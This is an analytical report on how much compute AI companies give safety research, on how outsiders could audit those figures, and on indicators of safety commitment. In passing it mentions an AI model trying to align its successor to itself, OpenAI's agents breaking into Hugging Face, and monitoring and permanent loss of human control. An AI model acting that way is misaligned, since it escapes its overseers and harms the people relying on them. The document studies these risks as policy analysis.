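Gan asks whether a company that wants more safety compute should take it from customers or from capability research. In the reference case of Gan's model, one company gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Total compute doubles every six months. The company takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. The danger during this period is that humans permanently lose control of AI.

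The speed of capability progress is proportional to the square root of the compute that capability research gets. Halving that compute cuts the speed to about 71% (the square root of 0.5), and the company would finish about four months late. If total compute were not growing, it would finish seven and a half months late.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, at this rate:

Growth of S per month = 0.086 × [0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share ÷ 5%)]

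At the reference safety share of 5%, half of the learning would happen even without dedicated compute, for example from studying models already in use. The other half rises with the square root of safety compute, so raising the share to 14.8% nearly triples the compute but speeds up learning by only 36%.

Knowledge then lowers the hazard, which is the chance of catastrophe per month if none has happened yet:

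Hazard = (danger of running AI at this level + danger of each advance × speed of advance) × e^(−S)

Each increase of 0.69 in S halves every later hazard. S rises by that much in about eight months at the reference share, and in about six at 14.8%. The danger of running AI builds up every month, so a slower company faces it for longer at each level of capability, while the danger of each advance depends only on how far capability goes. Slowing down therefore adds some exposure, but also gives safety knowledge more time to grow before the most dangerous models arrive.

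Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives a total, H:

Probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

A regulator in the model chooses the shares that minimize this probability, within two limits. First, customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. Second, no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, which represents the risk that a rival overtakes the company. Gan assumes that the value of customer services is proportional to the square root of the compute used to provide them. Cutting customers' share of compute from 45% to 35.2%, a 22% reduction, therefore removes only 11.5% of the value and frees enough compute for a safety share of 14.8%.

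### Why the cheaper source depends on a threshold

A company that takes compute for safety research from its customers reduces their services immediately but doesn't delay any new model. Taking the compute from capability research delays better models, and it also means the company finishes that research later and must wait longer to use those chips for something else. How much this wait matters depends on how many of the freed chips customers could use.

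Starting from a safety share of 14.8%, Gan compares what happens when safety gets one more percentage point of compute:

| | Taken from customers | Taken from capability research, if customers can use all the freed chips | Taken from capability research, if customers can use none of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services lost (index units) | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Reduction in H | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
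| Reduction in H per unit lost | 0.084 | 0.062 | 0.111 |

Taking compute from capability research reduces the hazard by 25% more than taking it from customers, because slower capability research gives safety knowledge more time to grow. But if customers can use all the chips freed when capability research finishes, they lose so much from the slowdown that taking compute from them directly is better. The two sources are equally good if customers can use 63.5% of the company's compute after capability research finishes, and capability research is the better source if they can use less.

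The threshold rises as the regulator allows larger sacrifices, because each additional chip taken from customers hurts them more than the last. If the regulator lets customers lose more than about 30% of their services, capability research becomes the better source of chips even when customers can use every freed chip.

### What the results assume

The results for compute taken entirely from customers are:

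| Policy | If full speed has a 75% risk | If full speed has a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Safety stays at 5% | 75% | 25% |
| Safety gets 14.8% throughout | 58% | 16% |
| Safety gets more at first, then less | 51% | 14% |

The last policy gives safety research more than a third of all compute at the start and reduces that share to 5% by halfway through the growth in capability. The share is highest early because knowledge gained then protects people for longer, and because customers lose less while the company has fewer chips and weaker models. The falls from 75% to 51% and from 25% to 14% are the same result, because the policy cuts H by just under half in both cases.

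The risks of 75% and 25% are assumptions. Gan took 75% from the AI Futures Project, which offered it "for the sake of example", and used 25% as a lower case. The AI Futures Project also guessed that strict safety rules might reduce the risk to 40%. Gan reinterpreted this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and used it to set how productive safety research is. The best policy would leave a risk of 58% instead of 51% if the pause reduced the risk only to 50%, and 43% if the pause reduced it to 30%.

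The model gives much worse results under other assumptions. If safety research is a quarter as productive and the underlying dangers are unchanged, full speed leads to catastrophe 98% of the time, and a constant safety share of 14.5% lowers this only to 97%. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends when AI outperforms top experts, perhaps because AI still under human control can help align its successors. If the danger instead continues from the level it had reached by then and declines only as knowledge grows, the same safety share leaves the risk above 99%. So the 51% result mostly shows what happens if safety research works well and is needed for only a limited time.

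Nobody has measured how fast extra compute produces safety knowledge, so the diminishing returns are also an assumption. If returns diminish faster than the square root implies, then under the model companies should slow capability research rather than leave safety as it is, because more time helps all safety learning while more chips help only part of it. If nine-tenths of the learning needed no dedicated compute, capability research would be the better source of compute for safety, however many freed chips customers could use.

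Dual-use results raise the estimated risk only slightly. If each chip used for safety also speeds up capability research as much as a fifth of a chip used for capability research would, a constant safety share of 14.5% leaves the risk at 58.7% instead of 58.1%. The AI Futures Project assumes the same ratio when it treats the side effects of a 25% safety share as an extra 5% for capability research. But that ratio is a guess too, and Gan assumes that the regulator can see how the company uses its chips.

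The advice to do more safety research early conflicts with the AI Futures Project's view that most of a slowdown should come late, when the danger is greatest and more capable AI can help with safety research. Gan assumes in the baseline that safety research doesn't become more productive as AI improves. Safety's share would rise relative to customers' share only if safety research became more than about three times as productive over the period. That seems possible if AI agents take over much of the work, so the case for concentrating safety research at the start is weak.

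Gan's conclusion about today's companies is also uncertain. In the model, if capability research takes more than 64% of all compute, slowing it is the better choice whatever customers can use. Anthropic's filing shows that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, and Gan concludes that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research. But the 73% includes free users and safety research. Removing safety's 6% share of R&D compute, and up to $0.64 billion for free access, leaves between 62% and 69%, a range that includes the 64% threshold. Some of what remains is internal use by staff who don't do AI research. Gan acknowledges that capability research's true share could be below the threshold.

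Gan's assumption about how the value of customer services grows with compute matters even more. If their value rises with the fourth root of compute instead of the square root, capability research should always give up some compute for safety. If value rises almost in proportion to compute, all the extra compute for safety research should come from customer services. The model is useful for showing which facts a regulator would need, but a company can't yet use it to decide where to get extra compute for safety research.

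Measured against the same totals, the proposals differ more than their percentages suggest:

| Proposal | Customers | Capability research | Safety research | Safety's share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's reference case | 45% | 50% | 5% | 9% |
| Gan's constant policy | 35% | 50% | 15% | 23% |
| One third of R&D, with customers at 45% | 45% | 37% | 18% | 33% |
| AI Futures Project's example | 70% | 5% | 25% | 83% |

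The third row applies Bengio and colleagues' proposal to compute alone, although they meant it for whole budgets. The AI Futures Project's 25% is the most demanding proposal because it is a share of all compute and leaves very little for capability research.

### Competitors who don't follow

A company that moves chips to safety on its own may fall behind rivals that don't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by racing, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if they slowed down together. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote that companies "must coordinate to slow down the race".

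How much a company would lose by acting alone depends on how much compute it shifts to safety. In Gan's model, a company that raised safety from 6% to 12% of its R&D compute, taking all of it from capability research, would slow its progress by about 3% and finish roughly 11 days late. Raising the share to one third would slow progress by 16% and delay the company by about two months. The objection to acting alone is therefore weak against doubling the present share and stronger against the one-third proposal, at least for a company whose lead is only a few weeks.

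Taking the compute from customers would avoid the delay, but the company would lose revenue. Its rivals could win those customers and buy more chips with the money. Gan's model leaves this out, because the company's compute grows at the same rate whatever the company does, and competition is represented only by a 12-month deadline.

A legal minimum would bind every company in a country equally, but not companies abroad. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker American models to steal or learn from. If so, Chinese companies would gain less from American restraint, but they would still gain something. The AI Futures Project wants international rules to replace domestic ones as early as possible.

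### Requiring safe outcomes instead of spending

A company can spend a great deal on safety and still release a dangerous model, so many people would regulate the risk directly. Bengio and Russell, who both signed the call for a one-third safety share, also wanted direct regulation. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, Bengio asked developers to "demonstrate the safety of their approach before training and deploying" AI systems. Russell said developers who can't do so should not be allowed to build or deploy them.

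Bengio and colleagues' paper proposes safety cases, structured arguments backed by evidence that a system's risk will stay within acceptable limits. The developer would have to prove its case, as makers of medical devices do. The government would set the limits and employ experts to check the argument. *Affirmative safety* (2024) bases a similar approach on how other industries manage risk.

The AI Futures Project thinks the ideal form of regulation is a limit on risk. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk each company creates, and the government might require each company's risk to stay below, for example, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. Three companies, each at that limit, would reach a combined 40% chance of catastrophe in about 17 months. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure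 per flight hour. The AI Futures Project admits that its limit is enormously high, but thinks companies might struggle to meet even that.

A limit on risk rewards anything that makes a company safer. For example, if a company caught a model trying to align its successor to itself, the best response might be to stop using the model immediately. That would lower the company's assessed risk but wouldn't help it meet a minimum for safety compute. A risk limit would also give the company a reason to choose a more expensive kind of model that people could monitor more easily.

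But nobody can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe as reliably as chip-hours. Assessors would have to rely heavily on judgement, companies would press them for lower estimates, and a government could use the process to punish a company it disliked. A minimum share is harder to misuse this way because the same percentage applies to everyone, although auditors would still have to check how each company used its chips.

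A company that only has to limit present risk may also neglect research that takes years to produce results. It could keep risk below 1% this month with better monitoring and do nothing about aligning much more capable systems. A minimum safety share makes most sense as a way to fund that long-term research. Meeting the minimum doesn't show that a particular model is safe enough to release, so a company should still have to prove that separately.

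## How outsiders could check a company's compute figures

A minimum share of compute for safety research can't work unless outsiders can check how a company uses its chips. Anthropic calculated its 6% from its own records, using its own rules for sorting them. Dean and Larsen propose a way for outsiders to check such figures, mainly so that companies can prove they have slowed capability research. A company would log all its computing, sort it into categories and publish the totals, which an outside auditor would then verify.

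### Logging and weighting the work

The log would account for every GPU-hour the company uses. Each entry would cover one workload, such as a training run or a stream of customer requests, and record the type of chip and the time of use. Entries for research jobs would also name the person responsible and point to the code and datasets. Entries for customer traffic would give the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the results feed into training. They would also include the conversation unless the company has agreed to keep no copy, so auditors would have to judge some traffic without reading it.

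Research entries also record which AI agent started a job and which further jobs or agents that job launched. Suppose a safety researcher asks an agent to improve a monitor, and the agent starts 200 training jobs. An auditor can use these links to trace all 200 jobs back to the researcher's request and see why they ran.

The company then converts its chip-hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. Suppose safety researchers use 10 million hours on old chips, each equivalent to half an H100, while capability researchers use 50 million hours on new chips, each equivalent to 2.5 H100s. Safety research uses 17% of the chip-hours but 3.8% of the compute. If the company counted each new chip as 1.5 H100s, safety's share would be 6.3%. Either weight could be defensible, because a new chip may be far faster at arithmetic but only slightly faster at moving data, and some jobs depend more on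 one than the other.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their conversion ratios. Outsiders would also need the hours for each type of chip to recalculate the shares.

### Where capability research begins

Dean and Larsen count compute as capability compute if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even if the same work also improves safety. This covers experiments on algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running AI agents that help with any of these. Together, AI classifiers and people would sort the workloads. Anthropic's rule for shared work is similar.

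Taken literally, "any" would leave very little in non-capability R&D, since almost anything researchers learn about a model might help someone improve it. But the proposal also describes it as work with minimal side effects on capability, which is easier to apply. Dean and Larsen admit they have no crisp definition. They think the exact line matters less than making sure a company can't get large capability gains from compute it has labelled as something else.

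Their rule gives a clear answer for some dual-use research. Getting the same quality from fewer human comparisons counts as capability research, even if the safety team does it to make models more honest. Testing whether feedback training teaches flattery would usually count as safety research. However, that test might lead to a better training method a year later, which nobody could have known when the company logged the job.

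Evaluations are harder to classify as safety or capability research because the same code can serve either purpose. A safety team may test a model's hacking skills to decide whether the company can release it. If developers run the same test every night to choose between training methods, it becomes capability research. The auditor would need to know who ran the test and how they used the scores.

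Anthropic's repairs to faulty reinforcement learning environments would count as capability work because they improved the company's training, even though they also made the models less likely to learn to cheat. Its training of a model on 80 faulty environments to study misbehaviour would count as non-capability research because it has little commercial use. The rule classifies work by how much it helps capability, so the non-capability category can leave out work that makes models much safer.

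Non-capability R&D differs from safety research because it leaves out dual-use safety work and can include research unrelated to safety, such as a study of how customers use a chatbot. A company that wanted outsiders to check its safety share would have to log safety research separately.

### The example disclosure

In Dean and Larsen's example, an imaginary company uses 64% of its compute for capability R&D and 19% to serve customers. Another 2% serves customers but produces text that the company later trains on. Counting that as capability work brings the capability total to 66%. Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse, use 4%, and non-capability R&D uses another 4%. The remaining 7% is idle, which includes spare chips, machines that are down and new racks that aren't in use yet.

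The company's non-capability research uses about 6% of its R&D compute, close to the safety share that Anthropic reported. If the company left the idle chips out of the total, capability's share would rise from 66% to 71% without any change in its research.

In a second disclosure, the company has slowed down, and capability R&D takes 20% of compute while customers get 51%. That leaves 29% for safeguards, other research and idle chips, up from 15%. If the idle share stayed at 7% and safeguards grew in line with customer traffic, non-capability research would have about 11% of all compute, or more than a third of R&D compute. Most of the freed chips would still go to customers, so outsiders can't tell from a large cut in capability research alone how much safety research has gained.

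Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a disclosure every two weeks, for example. Besides the totals, it would explain the company's methods, list discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve and estimate the error. It would also describe perhaps 30 non-capability projects, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to appear. If a fraction p of the compute in this category is really capability work, the chance of finding at least one such project among n descriptions is:

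Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With 30 descriptions, the chance of finding any misfiled work is 84% if the company has misfiled 6% of the category's compute, and 26% if it has misfiled 1%. Raising the chance to 95% in the 1% case takes about 300 descriptions, which a company publishing 30 every two weeks would reach within five months. The calculation holds only if the descriptions are honest and a reader can recognise capability research in them. It doesn't cover work that was never logged.

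### How much error would remain

Dean and Larsen don't think this basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under pressure to race would have strong reasons to misreport. Executives could lie, or employees could hide work from them. Staff could also gradually start labelling work favourably without intending to deceive, or move research to compute that the log doesn't cover. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies explicitly state that they aren't doing these things, which would make it harder to excuse a misleading report as a misunderstanding.

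Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat. This figure is an estimate for a proposed system and was not measured at a company. Any such limit depends on finding nearly all of the company's computing and sorting it correctly. Auditors can compare the total with chip purchases and electricity use, but those records don't show whether an experiment was for safety.

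What an error of 6% means for a safety share depends on what it is a percentage of. The most natural reading is 6% of all compute, since the disclosure divides up all compute. Suppose two-thirds of a company's compute goes to R&D and it reports that safety gets 6% of that, or 4% of all compute:

| What the 6% error is a share of | Error as a share of all compute | Possible safety share of R&D compute |
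|---|---|---|
| All compute | 6 percentage points | 0% to 15% |
| R&D compute | 4 percentage points | 0% to 12% |
| Safety's own compute | 0.24 percentage points | 5.6% to 6.4% |

Under either of the first two readings, an audit couldn't rule out that the company did no safety research, or confirm that it had doubled its share from 6% to 12%. A company that wants to look safe is more likely to overstate its share than understate it, so the lower end of each range matters most.

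The same audit would be accurate enough to verify the slowdown that Dean and Larsen have in mind. If a company reported 20% for capability R&D and the true figure was 26%, it would still have cut capability research by more than half. An audit could also provide useful evidence about a reported safety share of one third, since the true share would be at least 24% under the first reading.

Repeated disclosures would help with honest mistakes. If errors were independent from one report to the next, averaging a year's 26 reports would reduce an error of 6 percentage points to about 1.2. But if a company consistently classified the same capability project as safety, the average would overstate its safety compute by as much as a single report would.

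### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what outsiders can learn when a company gives them unusually good access. METR investigated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speedup came from AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave METR free tokens but didn't pay it.

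*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes the assessment at length on what METR could see. Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, internal staff surveys and its spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, but the agreed scope excluded the most sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information.

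METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the increase. So outsiders can use a company's private compute figures to answer a question that its public statements leave open.

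They can also find statements that are accurate but misleading. Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. It concluded that the public document "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A company could likewise mislead people about its safety share by choosing a defensible figure that leaves the wrong impression.

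However, readers of METR's assessment can't check most of its reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this was confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

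In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving others "a roadmap" for going faster, but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

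Outside assessments don't always involve such heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had no redactions that mattered to its conclusions beyond any it noted. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the acceleration assessment, describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions. The acceleration assessment was probably redacted more heavily because rivals could copy the methods that sped up Anthropic's research. A safety share is a single percentage and would reveal much less, although the logs behind it would be very sensitive.

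According to Bot Mutiny, METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. The account is secondhand and gives no reason for the decision. If it is accurate, Anthropic can't fairly ask people to treat the 6% as independently checked. It doesn't show that the 6% was wrong, though, since sorting thousands of jobs might have been too much for such a small team.

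### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who has access comparable to that of a company's own staff. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that six METR employees had this access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. McCandlish describes the arrangement as separate from the acceleration assessment. Anthropic plans to have such evaluators monitor the measurements it published in September, which include how it allocates compute.

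The evaluators can publish without Anthropic's approval. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that does narrower reviews, does need approval to publish.

Evaluators still cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Without customer data, it would be harder to confirm that computing labelled as customer service really served customers. Evaluators might also not understand some research jobs well enough to classify them if they cannot see the architecture details. Anthropic also treats information about compute as commercially sensitive, so evaluators might be able to check the safety share but not publish the hours behind it.

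In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the cybersecurity company Suzu Labs argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He says the evaluators would struggle just to keep up with internal documents. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams with decades of established practice. He is probably right about auditing everything the company does, but checking what share of its compute goes to safety is a much smaller task if the evaluators can choose jobs at random. Six people could review 300 jobs in just over a week, at an hour per job. Making sure the job log is complete would take longer and require different skills.

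Evaluators' independence is a more serious problem than their number. Companies choose their evaluators, and CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. According to Bot Mutiny, METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access. One member of METR's acceleration team had also discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

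METR has criticised Anthropic despite these pressures. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was too small.

### Cost, secrecy and reliability

Unlike an embedded evaluator, a formal auditor would have a right to complete records and a duty to report against a fixed standard. A regulator could also appoint the auditor, so the company couldn't replace one it disliked.

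| Method | Likely cost | What the company has to reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | Logging and staff time | Only what it publishes | Outsiders can't check the records |
| Embedded evaluators | A few million dollars a year | Most internal data, to a few people | The company chooses the evaluators and can limit access |
| Formal audit | Perhaps tens of millions of dollars a year | Complete records, to an auditor | Some work is hard to classify or find |

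Outside evaluators or auditors would be a minor expense for a frontier company. Six evaluators at $1 million each would cost $6 million a year, about 0.05% of Anthropic's annual spending on training, research and internal use at its early 2026 rate. Fifty auditors at the same price would cost about 0.4%. METR's policy of accepting no payment protects its independence, but it means donors would have to pay for its evaluators.

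Self-reporting becomes more reliable if the company can be punished for misreporting. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies start by reporting the figures in the safety framework they publish under SB 53, a California law, and move to financial disclosures or a specific regulation as soon as possible. They expect a chief executive and board facing real liability to check the figures much more carefully. Liability would do less to prevent a company from choosing a generous definition of safety research, because its lawyers could defend the definition.

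Using embedded evaluators is the best next step for checking a safety share. They are already inside one company and could test a random sample of its compute jobs within weeks, though they would need access to its research code. A formal audit is worth its extra cost if a law sets a minimum share, or if companies are slowing down on the condition that their rivals do too. In the second case, companies would also need to involve the government, because Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that an agreement among rivals to slow development could break American antitrust law.

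Secrecy would be the hardest issue in an agreement between countries. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* compares the problem to the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections could settle whether a tremor was an earthquake or an underground test, but inspectors could also use them to spy. The two countries never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year didn't ban underground tests.

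Better technology could reduce this conflict. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* recommends investing in secure hardware and other methods that let countries prove compliance without exposing sensitive information. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* offers a first high-level design, and its author wants critics to look for flaws on paper before anyone tests it in a laboratory. A secure chip might prove how long a job ran and which code it used, but a person would still have to decide whether that job was safety research.

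## Which figures show commitment to safety

An auditor could verify what share of its compute a company uses for safety and still not know what its managers do when safety conflicts with a launch. Outsiders need other figures to judge that, and most of the available ones are easy to misread.

### Four tests of an indicator

A good indicator of commitment should rise and fall with the safety work a company really does. It should be hard to improve without doing more of that work, and two companies that do the same work should get about the same number. It should also change before harm occurs, while managers can still correct the problem. No common figure passes all four tests. The ratings below are judgements, not measurements:

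| Indicator | Tracks real effort | Hard to inflate | Comparable between companies | Changes early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety share of R&D compute | Partly, since it misses theory | Only with an audit | Only under shared rules | Yes |
| Safety spending | Partly, since prices and pay affect it | No | Partly | Yes |
| Safety staff in FTEs | Fairly well | Partly | Only under a shared definition | Yes |
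| Senior safety researchers who stay | Partly | Mostly | Fairly well | Often late |
| Safety publications | Weakly | No | Weakly | No |
| Compute requests granted | Well, if counted in chip-hours | Partly | Yes, next to capability teams | Yes |
| Time for testing before release | Partly | Partly | Only with similar access | Yes, but only just before release |

The figures that best show commitment to safety are those a company can improve only by giving something up. Granting a safety team's request for 1,000 chips delays someone else's experiment, and longer testing before a release delays revenue. The number of blog posts is less informative because a company gives up almost nothing to publish another one, and posts usually appear months after the work.

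An advantage of measuring safety spending is that it includes theorists, who barely affect the share of compute used for safety. But a company that raised its safety researchers' pay by half would report a much larger safety budget without getting any more research that year.

Retention of senior safety researchers is hard to fake, but the groups are so small that luck can change the rate a lot. If a company normally keeps 80% of its staff each year, a group of ten has a 12% chance of losing four or more in a year by luck. Resignations can also come long after the problem that caused them, as at OpenAI, where the Superalignment team ran short of chips months before its leaders left.

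The proportion of compute requests that managers grant would have shown that shortage as it happened, but the result depends on whether one counts requests or chip-hours. Suppose a safety team makes 95 requests for 1,000 chip-hours each and five for large runs of 336,000 chip-hours each. If managers grant all the small requests and refuse all the large ones, they grant 95% of the requests but only about 5% of the chip-hours.

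A company that publishes the approval rate for its safety teams' compute requests should publish the same rate for its capability teams, so that outsiders can tell a general shortage of chips from a low priority for safety. It should also publish the total hours requested, because the approval rate can look better if researchers who expect a refusal stop asking, or worse if others ask for twice what they need.

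### Time allowed for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing its models from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 had six months of testing, while testers had only days for the newer and more capable o3. The Financial Times spoke to eight people familiar with the matter and also reported that OpenAI was putting fewer resources into tests, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

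Greater efficiency is unlikely to explain the whole cut in testing time, because the sources described the testing as less thorough as well as shorter. Still, shorter testing isn't always worse. Testers had to invent many of their methods for GPT-4 and could reuse some of them on later models, and automated tests can do in a day what once took people weeks.

The best public evidence of what has happened since comes from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies. The institute asked companies for the longest continuous access they had given any outside evaluator before releasing their most capable model. Only two answered, and both chose "more than two weeks" from a list that also offered "more than three" and "more than five". That is longer than a few days but far shorter than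 six months. These answers don't show that testing has recovered, because the question covered only the evaluator with the most time, while the 2025 reports also covered OpenAI's own staff.

The number of days also means little without knowing what testers could do in them. Detecting behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 tasks with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 trials, as explained earlier. Suppose the company caps a tester at 1,500 trials a day:

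| Days of access | Trials | Chance of seeing the behaviour at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7,500 | 53% |
| 14 | 21,000 | 88% |
| 20 | 30,000 | 95% |

Without a cap, a tester with enough money could run all 30,000 trials in a day. All three companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's question about limits said they capped outside testers, but at higher limits than ordinary customers. The kind of access also varied. Google DeepMind gave testers a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro with the relevant safety filters switched off. Two other companies went further and provided a version that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

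Evaluators may also lack the staff to use the time they are given to test a model. OpenAI said in its survey response that METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly, because METR had limited capacity and was already working on a longer assessment with OpenAI.

Testing can also come too late. In the survey, one company said outside tests had finished before many of its own teams began using the model, and another said they hadn't. Tests that finish after that point can still protect customers, but they can't prevent harm from the model's use inside the company. A company should therefore report how many working days passed between giving testers a nearly final model and deploying it widely to its own staff, and how many passed before deploying it widely to the public.

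### How a target distorts a measure

Any of these figures becomes less reliable once a company has a reason to improve it. This is Goodhart's law, which *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) quotes as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The hypothetical company introduced earlier uses 6 million of its 100 million R&D chip-hours for safety research. If it promised to double that share to 12%, doing so honestly would mean moving another 6 million chip-hours, worth about $16 million at October's rental price, from capability research to safety research. But it could also report 12% without changing any experiments, by relabeling 4 million chip-hours of training on human feedback and 2 million of routine capability tests as safety work.

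Relabelling can inflate a company's safety figures even when its executives are honest. If safety jobs get priority in the compute queue, a researcher with a borderline project has a good reason to describe it as safety work. A hundred such decisions could raise the safety share substantially, even though each might be defensible on its own.

The same thing can happen with results. Ren and colleagues tested whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything besides general capability. They gathered the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. After putting the scores on a common scale, they found the weighted combination on which the models differed most:

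Capability score of a model = sum of (its score on each test × that test's weight)

This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to score worse on the safety benchmark.

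| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Reading long texts, used in research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
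| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first four benchmarks in the table tracked capability as closely as the capability tests did. A company could have raised its scores on those four by training a bigger model and reported the increase as progress on safety.

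BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, uses ambiguous questions to test whether a model falls back on stereotypes. For contrast, its creators included versions that supply the missing information. Scores on these versions had a 76.8% correlation with capability, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind and other developers reported them as a measure of safety.

A measure can also be useful for some comparisons but not others. The Brier score measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from actual outcomes. It can show which of two techniques makes one model's confidence more realistic. Across different language models, however, it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, so ranking models by Brier score mostly ranks them by accuracy.

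The study's correlations may have changed by 2026, since its models were far weaker than current ones. A high correlation means that a better score is poor evidence of extra safety work. The property can still be important, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer whatever the reason. The negative correlations are more useful for judging commitment. If sycophancy tends to get worse as models improve, a company whose newer models are less sycophantic has probably worked on it.

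Later evidence shows that a safety benchmark can be misleading even when researchers are trying to improve only safety. In a 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues, the best method on one prompt injection benchmark was almost useless or harmful on two others. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting how strongly each new safety benchmark correlates with capability. That would help identify capability gains presented as safety progress, but not methods that work on only one benchmark.

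### Measuring spending and researchers' time

Companies could collect better figures than they publish. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics for tracking how much AI research is now automated and whether people can still oversee it. Several concern money and staff, and these could also show how a company treats its safety teams.

One is the capital share of R&D spending:

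Capital share = compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending × 100

Chan and colleagues propose capital share, the fraction of a company's spending that goes to chips, as a sign of automation, because a company that replaces researchers with AI agents spends more on chips and less on pay. It doesn't measure the fraction spent on safety, and it can change for reasons other than automation. For example, a company that spends $70 million on chips and $30 million on everything else has a capital share of 70%. If chip prices rise 30%, that share rises to about 75% even if the research stays the same.

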